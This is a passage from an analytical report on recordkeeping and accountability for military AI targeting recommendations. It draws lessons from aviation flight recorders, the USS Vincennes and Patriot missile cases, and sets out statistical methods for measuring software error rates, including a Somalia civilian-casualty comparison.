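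International proposals are broader than the American bills but much less specific. The *Blueprint for Action*, which about 60 states endorsed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, covers decision support as well as weapons. One of its aims is that relevant personnel should be able to understand and trace the outputs of military AI. In 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent panel initiated by the Dutch government, published *Responsible by Design*, which calls on states to build human responsibility into military AI from the design stage onwards. A decision record would be one way to do this. Neither document is binding, and neither specifies what an army should store about a single recommendation.

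The United Nations talks in Geneva could produce firmer rules, but they cover a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. None of the principles requires recordkeeping. Later drafts by the treaty's expert group mention traceability alongside qualities such as reliability and predictability.

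The word describes a quality of autonomous weapons there. The group's working description covers only weapons that engage the target themselves, which excludes software that recommends a building to an analyst. In November 2026 governments agreed to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons. If they keep the working description, the rules will not apply directly to Lavender, the Gospel or most uses of Maven.

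Traceability rules for autonomous weapons could apply indirectly to target recommendations. For example, headquarters software might propose forty vehicles as targets, a commander might approve the list, and a drone might then find and attack the vehicles without further approval. The drone would be acting as an autonomous weapon in that last step. If a rule required its user to be able to trace why it attacked a particular vehicle, the user would have to trace the attack back to the list, and so to the software's recommendation. Such a rule would not cover strikes in which a pilot released the bomb, which probably still make up the great majority of strikes on recommended targets.

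States could also widen the subject, but the treaty's members work by consensus, so any one of them can block the change. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and the resolution it adopted in December 2024 on AI in the military domain is not limited to weapons. However, its resolutions do not bind states, and they would be a slow way to get armies to keep records such as screenshots. National law looks more promising for the next few years.

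### Objections to a records duty

A commander has the same duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians whether the information comes from a scout or a neural network. American and Russian diplomats have both argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law already governs new weapons, and on this view an extra rule about software would add nothing. The argument is less convincing about evidence, because an investigator who could question a scout can't examine a model that its supplier has since replaced.

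Officials also worry about speed, which is a priority of the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy. Automatic logging hardly slows reviewers, but asking them to type a reason does. If each reason takes ten seconds to type, a thousand recommendations a day would take nearly three hours of staff time. Those ten seconds add less than 2 percent to a ten-minute review, but almost a quarter to a 42-second one. The delay falls mainly on the fastest approvals, which an investigator would most want to see explained. A sensible rule could let soldiers under immediate attack add their reasons afterwards, with the later time shown.

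Kelly and Schiff both want records of "decision logic", but a neural network has no list of reasons for an engineer to save. Kelly's qualifier, "practicable", allows for this. Under HALO, a strict defense secretary might conclude that no system with a neural network could comply and that the Pentagon had to stop using all of them. A more relaxed one might accept an explanation written by a language model, which could be misleading. The senators presumably want neither outcome. They could limit "decision logic" to what engineers can save, such as the model version and the threshold, and keep the qualifier for the few items that are impracticable. This would also remove the Pentagon's best argument for applying the qualifier to everything else.

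Finally, a state might refuse to keep records that its enemies don't keep, because only its own mistakes would then be easy to prove. This objection has some force against a treaty, because one army can't inspect another's classified logs. Depositing hashes with a neutral body would expose later changes to a log, but not events that an army had left out. The objection is much weaker against a national law. The United States already requires its forces to follow rules that some of its enemies ignore, and it can open decision records to its own inspectors while keeping them secret from those enemies.

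## What do flight recorders and combat-system recorders teach?

US airliners have had to carry flight recorders since the late 1950s. Aviation authorities have therefore had to decide how long to keep a recording and who may use it, and the Senate bills leave both questions open. In combat, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* recorded the data behind a disastrous decision in 1988, but the Patriot missile batteries used in the 1991 Gulf War recorded too little to show how well they had worked.

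### What the black boxes hold

An airliner has two recorders in crash-resistant cases. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls, which show what the aircraft did. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and any other sound that reaches a microphone above their heads. This recording helps explain why the crew acted as it did. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can also use the recording to work out engine speed and find out when a stall warning sounded.

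Flight-recorder rules grew out of unexplained crashes. In the early 1950s, the Australian chemist David Warren helped investigate the loss of several Comets, the first jet airliners. He then built a device that recorded cockpit speech alongside instrument readings. Australian officials showed little interest until an airliner crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in 1960, killing 29 people, and the inquiry could not find the cause. Australia then became the first country to require voice recorders. The United States followed in 1966 with a minimum recording time of 30 minutes.

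US rules now require airliners to carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, and many charter and business aircraft to carry a voice recorder. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), usually extracts the recordings in its own laboratory. The FAA can obtain the data through the NTSB, and the recorder eventually goes back to its owner.

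Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder, which the law does not require and which has no crash protection. Airlines use it to look for problems in ordinary flights before they lead to an accident. This may be a closer model for targeting software than the black box, because a military that receives a thousand recommendations a day can look for patterns in them without waiting for a disaster.

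### The lost voices of Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a nearly new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out at about 14,800 feet. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the flight data survived, but the surviving cockpit audio began about 80 minutes after the blowout, more than an hour after the aircraft landed.

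The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over anything older. The airline's manual required the crew to stop it, if possible, by pulling a circuit breaker once the aircraft was secure. Nobody did so before maintenance staff arrived, and by then the recorder had overwritten the audio from the flight. Investigators could not tell whether anything besides noise had prevented the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the interphone, so they did not know whether the remedy was better equipment, a new procedure or more training.

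Another record was missing at the factory. Boeing workers had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and somebody closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody created one. None of the staff interviewed said they knew who had opened the panel. A longer recording time would have saved the cockpit audio, which supports a minimum retention period for targeting software's records. The missing removal record also supports automatic logging, because a retention rule can't preserve a record that staff never made.

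Voice recorders work best after serious crashes, which usually cut the power and so preserve the last two hours of audio. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps flying or sits at the gate with its power on, and the recorder overwrites the audio. The NTSB lists more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that lost evidence this way. In 2017, an Air Canada crew mistook a taxiway at San Francisco for a runway and flew low over waiting aircraft. The recorder overwrote the audio before the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was.

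Targeting software is in this position after every mistaken strike. After the bomb destroyed the invented building, the analyst's terminal still had power, and the unit received no notice that its records were now evidence. This is another reason to save the records automatically at the time of the strike.

Reminders have not reliably led crews to preserve recordings. In 2002 the NTSB asked for a rule that crews deactivate the recorder immediately after a reportable event. The FAA sent airlines advice instead, and crews were still forgetting two decades later. After the 2024 accident, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for preserving the recording, which at least means that it no longer depends on one person remembering.

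Congress chose a more reliable remedy in 2024 and raised the minimum recording time from two hours to 25. The requirement already applies to new airliners, and airlines have until 16 May 2030 to re-equip existing ones, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026. The FAA estimates that the longer recording adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft, whereas a replacement recorder for an existing one costs about $25,000. The comparison favours writing a logging requirement into the first contract, even though software is easier to alter than an aircraft.

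A 25-hour cockpit voice recorder would have preserved the audio from Flight 1282 even if nobody had pulled the circuit breaker that night. About a day of audio is enough for aviation because most serious incidents come to light quickly, but targeting records would have to be kept much longer.

### What the *Vincennes* tapes showed

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

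The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, displays and weapons, had recorded the engagement on tape. The Navy sent the tapes to a laboratory in Virginia under a documented chain of custody. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the tapes contained the airliner's position, height and speed second by second. Engineers could also reconstruct every button press by the console operators and the information available on their readouts. The data contradicted the crew's accounts on several points.

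| | Crew reports and memories | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending; several men remembered 7,800 feet | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code associated with F-14s | A civilian code only |

The 7,800 feet was a real reading, but the men had attached it to the wrong moment. The wreck of the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. A sincere and precise witness can still be wrong about when something happened, and an inquiry without the tapes would have heard several such witnesses corroborate one another.

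The record of button presses helped explain the military code. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that read identification signals did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so it kept reading signals from near the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A log of the system's output alone would not have revealed this. The investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recommended that the Navy look into making the device follow the selected aircraft.

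The tapes did not show why one operator called out a falling altitude while his own readout showed a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the evidence to what he expected. The report also gives a simpler possible explanation, that he read out the shrinking distance and others took it for altitude. A recording of the ship's internal voice circuits could have settled the matter, but the investigators apparently had none, so they had the equivalent of a flight data recorder without a cockpit voice recorder.

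The captain, Will Rogers, relied on these spoken reports. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, and the officer advising him did not check his own readout. The report concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source. A record of a target recommendation would therefore be incomplete if it stored what the software proposed but not what a colleague told the reviewer about it.

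False information had meanwhile reached the public. The ship's first detailed report repeated that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. That August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with the investigation's findings.

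Better evidence did not lead to punishment. Fogarty recommended none, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the one mild letter of censure, issued to the officer who had passed on the altitude reports without checking them. The Department of Defense did receive proposals for better displays, training and research on combat stress. Whether Rogers acted reasonably is still open to dispute, but his critics and defenders can use the same altitude data.

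### The Patriots that nobody could grade

In early 1991 the US Army used Patriot missiles against the Scud missiles Iraq was firing at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable ones were available, but American commanders declined to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Israeli commanders did use them, and the data exposed a dangerous fault.

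The Patriot's computer lost a little precision each time it converted its running clock into the form it needed for tracking. The error grew with the time since the last restart, so the radar looked further and further from where the Scud would be:

| Hours since restart | Clock error in seconds | Shift in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February the Army received the Israeli data, showing that the tracking window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Because the shift was proportional to time, it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours (20 × 20 ÷ 8), and the system could then no longer track a Scud. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long.

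Four days later a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the area had been running for more than 100 hours and never engaged the missile. The corrected software arrived the next day. A restart every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small. The recordings had revealed the error, but nobody had used them to write an instruction that a battery commander could follow.

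The shortage of data also made it impossible to say how often the Patriot had succeeded. In *Operation Desert Storm*, his April testimony to Congress for the GAO, Davis (1992) called the project manager's assessment of the missile's overall performance unsupported. That September, the GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the engagements that the Army counted as successes with high confidence. It found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9 percent of engagements. For another 16 percent, it found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the missiles had come close to each other.

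The low figures mean that the Army could not support its assessment, but they do not prove that the other Patriots missed, and critics could not conclusively refute the Army's assessment. A military that keeps records of approvals but not of strike results will have the same difficulty showing how often its targeting software is right. The commanders' fear of a shutdown was reasonable in a war, so engineers must ensure that a recorder failure cannot stop the system it records.

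### A promise not to blame

Pilots often know better than anyone what went wrong, but they have good reason to stay silent if they expect to be prosecuted. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, addresses this by making accident prevention the sole objective of safety investigators, who do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and police can pursue a case separately. States must also protect cockpit recordings and witness statements, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and later ones.

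American law adds firmer limits. The NTSB may publish a transcript of cockpit audio but not the audio itself, and the FAA may not use a voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. When the FAA proposed the 25-hour rule, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. One pilots' union objected that other countries were using recordings to prosecute crews, contrary to Annex 13. The FAA answered that its own restrictions would not change, but conceded that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the device back.

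The union had reason for concern. After an airliner crashed in New Zealand in 1995, killing four people, the police obtained the voice recording and prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter. A jury acquitted him in 2001.

Recorders are of little use if nobody knows there was an incident to investigate, so aviation also depends on voluntary reports. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days,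 but not for crimes or accidents.

An analyst would probably be more willing to report a near miss to Senator Kelly's proposed repository if an office outside the chain of command ran it.

### Two boards for one crash

The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft, but the US armed services make a similar separation in their own rules. After a serious Air Force crash, a safety board usually investigates first and may promise witnesses confidentiality. Commanders may not use these confidential statements, or the board's analysis, to discipline anyone. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that the Air Force could also withhold such statements when people requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

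A separate accident board then gathers evidence for lawsuits, possible discipline and the public. It receives the same factual material as the safety board, such as flight data and maintenance records, but not the explanations witnesses gave that board in confidence. It has to interview the witnesses again, without promising confidentiality.

This arrangement usually doesn't cover mistaken strikes. The safety rules are mainly for accidents, and a crew that hits the building it aimed at has not had an accident in that sense, even if an analyst misidentified the building. Commanders tend to order an administrative investigation instead, and because its findings can support discipline as well as reforms, witnesses have less reason to be frank.

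### Can one record serve learning and prosecution?

An army could separate the two purposes in several ways, and most of them have a precedent.

| Design | Precedent | What learners get | What prosecutors get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file for every purpose | *Vincennes* inquiry | Full data, cautious testimony | The whole file | Witnesses protect themselves |
| Shared log, confidential interviews | Air Force boards | Full data and frank testimony | The log and new interviews | Needs two teams |
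| Sealed log that an authority can open | Cockpit recordings under Annex 13 | Everything | Only what the authority releases | The state may refuse every request |
| Anonymous reports beside the log | NASA's reporting system | Near misses and patterns | The log | Reports cannot be checked against one strike |

The shared log with confidential interviews looks best for target recommendations. For the invented building, both teams would receive the model version, the images, the screenshot and the 42 seconds. Suppose the analyst later admits in a confidential interview that a supervisor had told everyone to clear the queue by three o'clock. A safety team could use that statement to change the workload. A prosecutor would keep access to any evidence that existed on the night of the strike, but would have to find other evidence of the order or question the analyst separately.

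The reason the analyst selected when approving, "matches known pattern", is a harder case. It resembles testimony because a person supplied it, but it belongs in the shared log because it is part of the decision and the analyst gave it before anyone knew the result. Sound recordings of a targeting room would be more like cockpit audio, since they would capture a lot of irrelevant talk. There is a better case for keeping them sealed unless a judge or inspector asks for them.

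Sealing the entire log would be a mistake. Annex 13 allows an authority to decide to disclose records, but a defence ministry with that power could refuse every time, citing candour and national security. Anonymous reports are a useful addition to the log, especially for recommendations that a reviewer rejected just in time, but they cannot replace it.

Confidential interviews also need a limit, because states have a duty to prosecute serious war crimes. A safety team should not be able to promise a witness secrecy for a confession to deliberate murder. If the team found signs of such a crime, it should stop and hand the case to criminal investigators. The line would be hard to draw where the team suspected recklessness, and soldiers would need to know the rule before they spoke.

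### An ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a machine had caused harm. They argued that the recorder would be useful only as part of a trustworthy investigation process.

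Most of what followed is research or voluntary guidance. Winfield, Jirotka and others staged mock accidents with social robots, with volunteers as witnesses, and in 2022 published a draft open standard for recorders in such robots. A 2021 transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE defines levels of information that a system could give accident investigators and other groups.

Recording rules for cars go further. A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 requires vehicles with automated lane-keeping to log when the system takes control, when it prompts the driver to resume control and when the driver does so. These few timestamps show whether the person or the machine was in control at a given moment, a question that also arises in targeting, but they don't show what the driver was looking at.

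No armed force appears to have adopted an ethical black box for target recommendations. The design would need changing because a recorder inside the detector would miss most of the decision. When a robot knocks someone over, most of the evidence is in the robot, but a target recommendation causes harm only after an analyst, a lawyer and a commander have acted on it, often on different computers.

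### Where the comparison breaks down

An airliner crash is obviously a failure. A strike is meant to destroy something and often to kill, so a terrible error can look like a success. The damage assessment for the invented building would have recorded a direct hit. Nobody would think to open the log until someone discovered that residents were inside, and the people best placed to know this may be relatives with no access to the army.

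Having an enemy limits what an investigator can collect and publish. Fogarty asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's recorders, wreckage and passenger list, but did not have them for his investigation. In aviation, states usually cooperate, and the findings go to every airline because all benefit from safer flying. A military that published why its detector mistook a repair garage for a workshop might teach an enemy how to disguise a workshop. It could still publish the general cause and share the full finding with cleared inspectors and other users of the software.

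Secrecy is harder to justify when it protects the investigating side from embarrassment. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which the Pentagon had not told the public in 1988. The tapes recorded the airliner's altitude accurately, but the government still decided which facts about the engagement to release.

Aviation reduces this problem by giving the evidence to an outsider. The NTSB was free to blame Boeing for inadequate training and oversight and criticise the FAA for ineffective enforcement. Fogarty, by contrast, was on the staff of Central Command, whose forces had fired the missiles, and his report went up the same chain of command for approval. An inspector general is more independent, but still works within the department it investigates. Congress could create a small permanent board with security clearances, its own engineers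 and a right to copy the logs, although the Pentagon would probably resist giving it access during a war.

Such a board could not study every strike in the depth that is standard in aviation. The NTSB took more than 17 months to report on Flight 1282, an accident in which nobody died, while the Iran campaign involved more than a thousand targets in its first day. The board would have to choose a few strikes for full investigation and sample the rest, much as airlines review data from ordinary flights. It would also need some power to make the military respond. The NTSB can only recommend changes. It recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and the last older airliners do not have to carry them until 2030.

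## What can a military learn from the records after an operation?

An after-action review usually reconstructs one operation. A military that pools its decision records from many operations can also find out how often its software is wrong, whether a new version is worse than the old one, and how many mistakes its analysts catch. It can't learn these things from a single record, because good and bad software are both often right and sometimes wrong.

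According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), formal methods and simulations can only partially assess AI systems before deployment, and the systems' opacity limits evaluation further.

### Two versions of one detector

Suppose a command uses version A of a detector in the first half of a campaign and version B in the second. A makes 600 recommendations and B makes 400. Afterwards, the command draws 100 at random from each and gives them to analysts who took no part in the original decisions and can't see the software's score or what the first reviewer did. The analysts find that the software misidentified the object in 4 of A's cases and 12 of B's.

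The difference is 8 percentage points, but another 100 cases from each version would have given slightly different numbers. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a standard error and a 95 percent interval:

standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.0379

interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0379 ≈ 0.006 to 0.154

If the command repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true difference. This one runs from 0.6 to 15.4 points, so B is probably worse, but the difference could be small or large. With 11 errors instead of 12, the interval would have included zero. The analysts checked a sixth of A's output and a quarter of B's, but the formula is meant for samples that are a tiny part of a much larger collection. Correcting for this would narrow the interval to roughly 1.5 to 14.5 points.

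If 12 percent of B's sample is wrong, the command should expect about 48 errors among all 400 of its recommendations (0.12 × 400), with a plausible range of 23 to 73. The same calculation for A gives 24. The analysts have found only 12 of B's errors, so about 36 more are probably among the 300 cases nobody has rechecked. At an hour a case, the 200 re-reviews would take one analyst five weeks, and checking B's remaining 300 cases would take another seven or eight.

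This comparison doesn't prove that the new software caused the additional errors, because the command may also have changed its mix of targets. Suppose both versions got 2 percent of vehicles and 14 percent of buildings wrong. If buildings made up a sixth of A's cases and five sixths of B's, the overall error rates would be 4 percent for A and 12 percent for B, although the versions were equally good. The command can test for this by comparing the versions on buildings alone, or by replaying B's stored inputs through version A.

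### Rejected cases in the sample

The sample has to include recommendations that analysts rejected, because those are where many of the software's errors end up. The 200 cases might divide like this:

| | Approved, software right | Approved, software wrong | Rejected, software right | Rejected, software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 78 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Version B | 67 | 3 | 21 | 9 |

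If the command had kept records only of approvals, it would have found error rates of 2.5 percent for A (2 of 80) and 4.3 percent for B (3 of 70). Most of the decline would have been hidden because the analysts were catching the additional errors, and they might miss more of them on a busier day.

The table also shows how well people and software work together. Analysts approved 80 percent of A's recommendations and 70 percent of B's, but a high approval rate could mean either accurate software or inattentive analysts. The share of errors they caught is more informative. They caught 2 of 4 for A and 9 of 12 for B. B's three wrong approvals are the most worrying number and the least certain. The estimate for B's whole output is about 12 wrong approvals, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 3 to 34.

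Analysts sometimes reject a recommendation when the software is right, as they did with 21 correct identifications from B. Some may have misread the image, and others may have refused to bomb a real workshop with flats against its wall. The command can tell these cases apart only if the record gives the reason for each rejection.

The choice of cases also affects what the command can learn. If ten of 1,000 strikes led to complaints and the command examined only those ten, it might find errors in eight, which would reveal almost nothing about the other 990. A unit that picked its own cases might favour those with clear pictures. An inspector could instead draw record numbers at random after the unit has deposited the hash of its log, because the unit can then no longer remove an awkward case without detection.

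A military can still learn about causes from known failures. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the US research organisation CNA, pooled thousands of incidents from wars including those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia to work out how civilians came to be harmed. In one case, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to a location where there were civilians and friendly forces, and attacked it. A review like this can show that such mix-ups recur, but not how often they happen per thousand decisions, because it leaves out the decisions that went well.

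### Falling performance and tired reviewers

The command can sort the errors by type of target and by confidence band, and sorting by confidence band is a calibration check on real operations. Using both together leaves few cases in each group. Four types of target and three confidence bands make twelve groups, with about eight of B's cases in each. If the analysts found no errors in one group, its true error rate could still be as high as 31 percent. Testing all twelve groups at the usual 95 percent standard also carries a 46 percent chance that at least one will look abnormal through luck alone. The command should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance or pool several months of records.

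Performance can also fall while the version stays the same, for example when leaves grow on the trees or the enemy starts painting its trucks. A small weekly sample would reveal this. Suppose the command rechecks 50 random cases a week and investigates if it finds six or more errors. At the normal error rate of 4 percent, chance would trigger an investigation less than once a year. If the rate rose to 12 percent, more than half of all weekly checks would trigger one, and the chance of an investigation within two weeks would be about four in five.

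A sudden rise in rejected recommendations or a change in the incoming images can warn of a problem even when no one knows which recommendations were correct. The monitoring company Fiddler says it helped build a system for the US Navy that arranges images by similarity so that engineers can see where a target-recognition model performs poorly. Fiddler presents the system as a success in its marketing material, but no Navy evaluation appears to be public.

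Workload is another reason errors get through. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that cutting target identification from a year to a month leaves fewer opportunities to verify targets. A military could use decision records to test this by taking all the software errors found on re-review and comparing the share that analysts caught on quiet shifts with the share they caught on busy ones. But busy shifts tend to come during offensives, when there is more smoke and targets move faster, so the comparison should match cases by target type and image quality. Otherwise the military might hire more analysts when it needed better images.

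### What was really in the building?

All these calculations require finding out what was at the target. This is the hardest step, and better logging does little to help.

Re-reviewers can find only the errors that their evidence reveals, so they need evidence that the original analyst didn't have, such as later images, captured documents or reports from residents. If they see the same nine-month-old image of the invented building, they may well agree that it is a weapons workshop. If they missed half of all errors, B's true error rate would be 24 percent, or about 96 of its 400 recommendations.

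Two people can judge each case separately, and how often they agree gives some idea of how reliable the verdicts are. But much of that agreement can be due to chance. If each of them labels 90 percent of cases "correct", they will agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 88 percent would then be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

An army can often check an analyst's rejections more easily than the approvals, where the truth matters more. A rejected building is still standing and the army can keep watching it, but an approved one may be rubble in enemy territory. Aerial video can confirm that the bomb hit the roof, but it can't show who was inside.

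On 1 April 2018, the United States bombed a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command announced the next day that the attack had killed five "terrorists" and, by its assessment, no civilians. A year later, the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. The Pentagon's investigation, made public in a story carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023), found that the Americans had mistaken the two for one adult man. If the command had evaluated its targeting the day after the strike, it would have recorded the strike as a complete success.

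The Nation found nearly identical wording about the absence of civilian casualties in many other Africa Command press releases. Internal documents that The Intercept (2020) obtained show that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. As of February 2020, after more than a decade of strikes and raids, it had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, the woman and child from El Buur. Some of the allegations may have been false, but if analysts used the official count to measure errors, nearly every strike would appear correct.

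A strike can also be wrong when the detection was correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi recounts the story of the survivor, who lost an arm and whose two friends died. He said the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. An engineer who checked only whether the detector had found a vehicle would count this as a success. The record therefore needs separate verdicts on whether the label was correct and whether the people or object were a lawful target.

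Official findings about civilian deaths may change long after an operation ends. In a report that became public in August 2026, the United States accepted that two of its strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). An error rate calculated in the autumn of 2025 would have missed both strikes unless the analysts had better information than the public did. A military should recalculate its error rates when findings change. It should also keep unverified results out of the training data, because a model trained on a repair garage mistakenly recorded as a destroyed military workshop may recommend other garages as targets.

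A review should count unknown outcomes separately. Suppose that 12 of B's 100 cases were definite errors and that in another 20 nobody could establish what the object had been. The error rate would be 12 percent if all the unknown cases were correct and 32 percent if all were wrong. The review should give both figures so that a commander can see from the gap how much the military still has to find out.

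### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders have tried to measure Maven's effect without any decision records. In November 2026, Airwars and the Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia. The Intercept's article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares the two years before December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reached an airbase in Somalia, with the two years after. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, and the casualty data come from Airwars, which lists alleged US strikes since 2007 and the civilians reported killed in them. The first three rows of figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept's article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

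| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The threefold rise in civilian deaths came mostly from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from strikes being deadlier on average.

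It is less certain that the typical strike became more dangerous for civilians. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). The formula from the two-version example gives a difference of about 6 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −4 to +17. Chance could explain that change, but it is unlikely to explain the increase in the number of strikes.

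Much besides Maven also changed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that for most of Barack Obama's presidency, US forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. A directive from President Trump, reported in March 2017, let US forces kill anyone in parts of Somalia whom they deemed a member. The Trump administration also loosened the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The two years "before Maven" therefore include about nine months under the new directive.

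The data also have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* states that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of its information on strikes before 2019, so a change in who was counting may have affected the data for the second period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it is hard to tell whose aircraft carried out an attack when several countries are active in Somalia. That problem is probably more serious for recent years than for 2015 to 2019.

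Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion. They don't show that Maven increased harm, and they can't rule out that it prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures.

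Above all, the study lacked a list of the strikes that Maven had assisted, which the Pentagon keeps secret. The Intercept called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. With decision records, an analyst could compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same district and month, under the same rules. The analyst could also see how many of the 153 strikes began with a detection by the software. Maven could have raised the number of deaths by finding more targets, which is one of its purposes, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. To count the dead, the analyst would still need sources like those Airwars uses.

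The Pentagon has occasionally disclosed Maven's role. A student died during a night of US airstrikes in early 2024, and Central Command's chief technology officer later said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes this as probably the military's first public statement about AI in individual strikes. But *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Anyone repeating Shabibi's comparison for 2026 would therefore have no official casualty figures to compare with local reports.

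The war in Iran would offer a much larger sample. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. A random sample of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error to one or two percentage points. But there would be almost no unassisted strikes for comparison, so the best evidence would come from differences between model versions, thresholds and workloads, which the military can study only if it recorded them.

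### Who studies the logs now?

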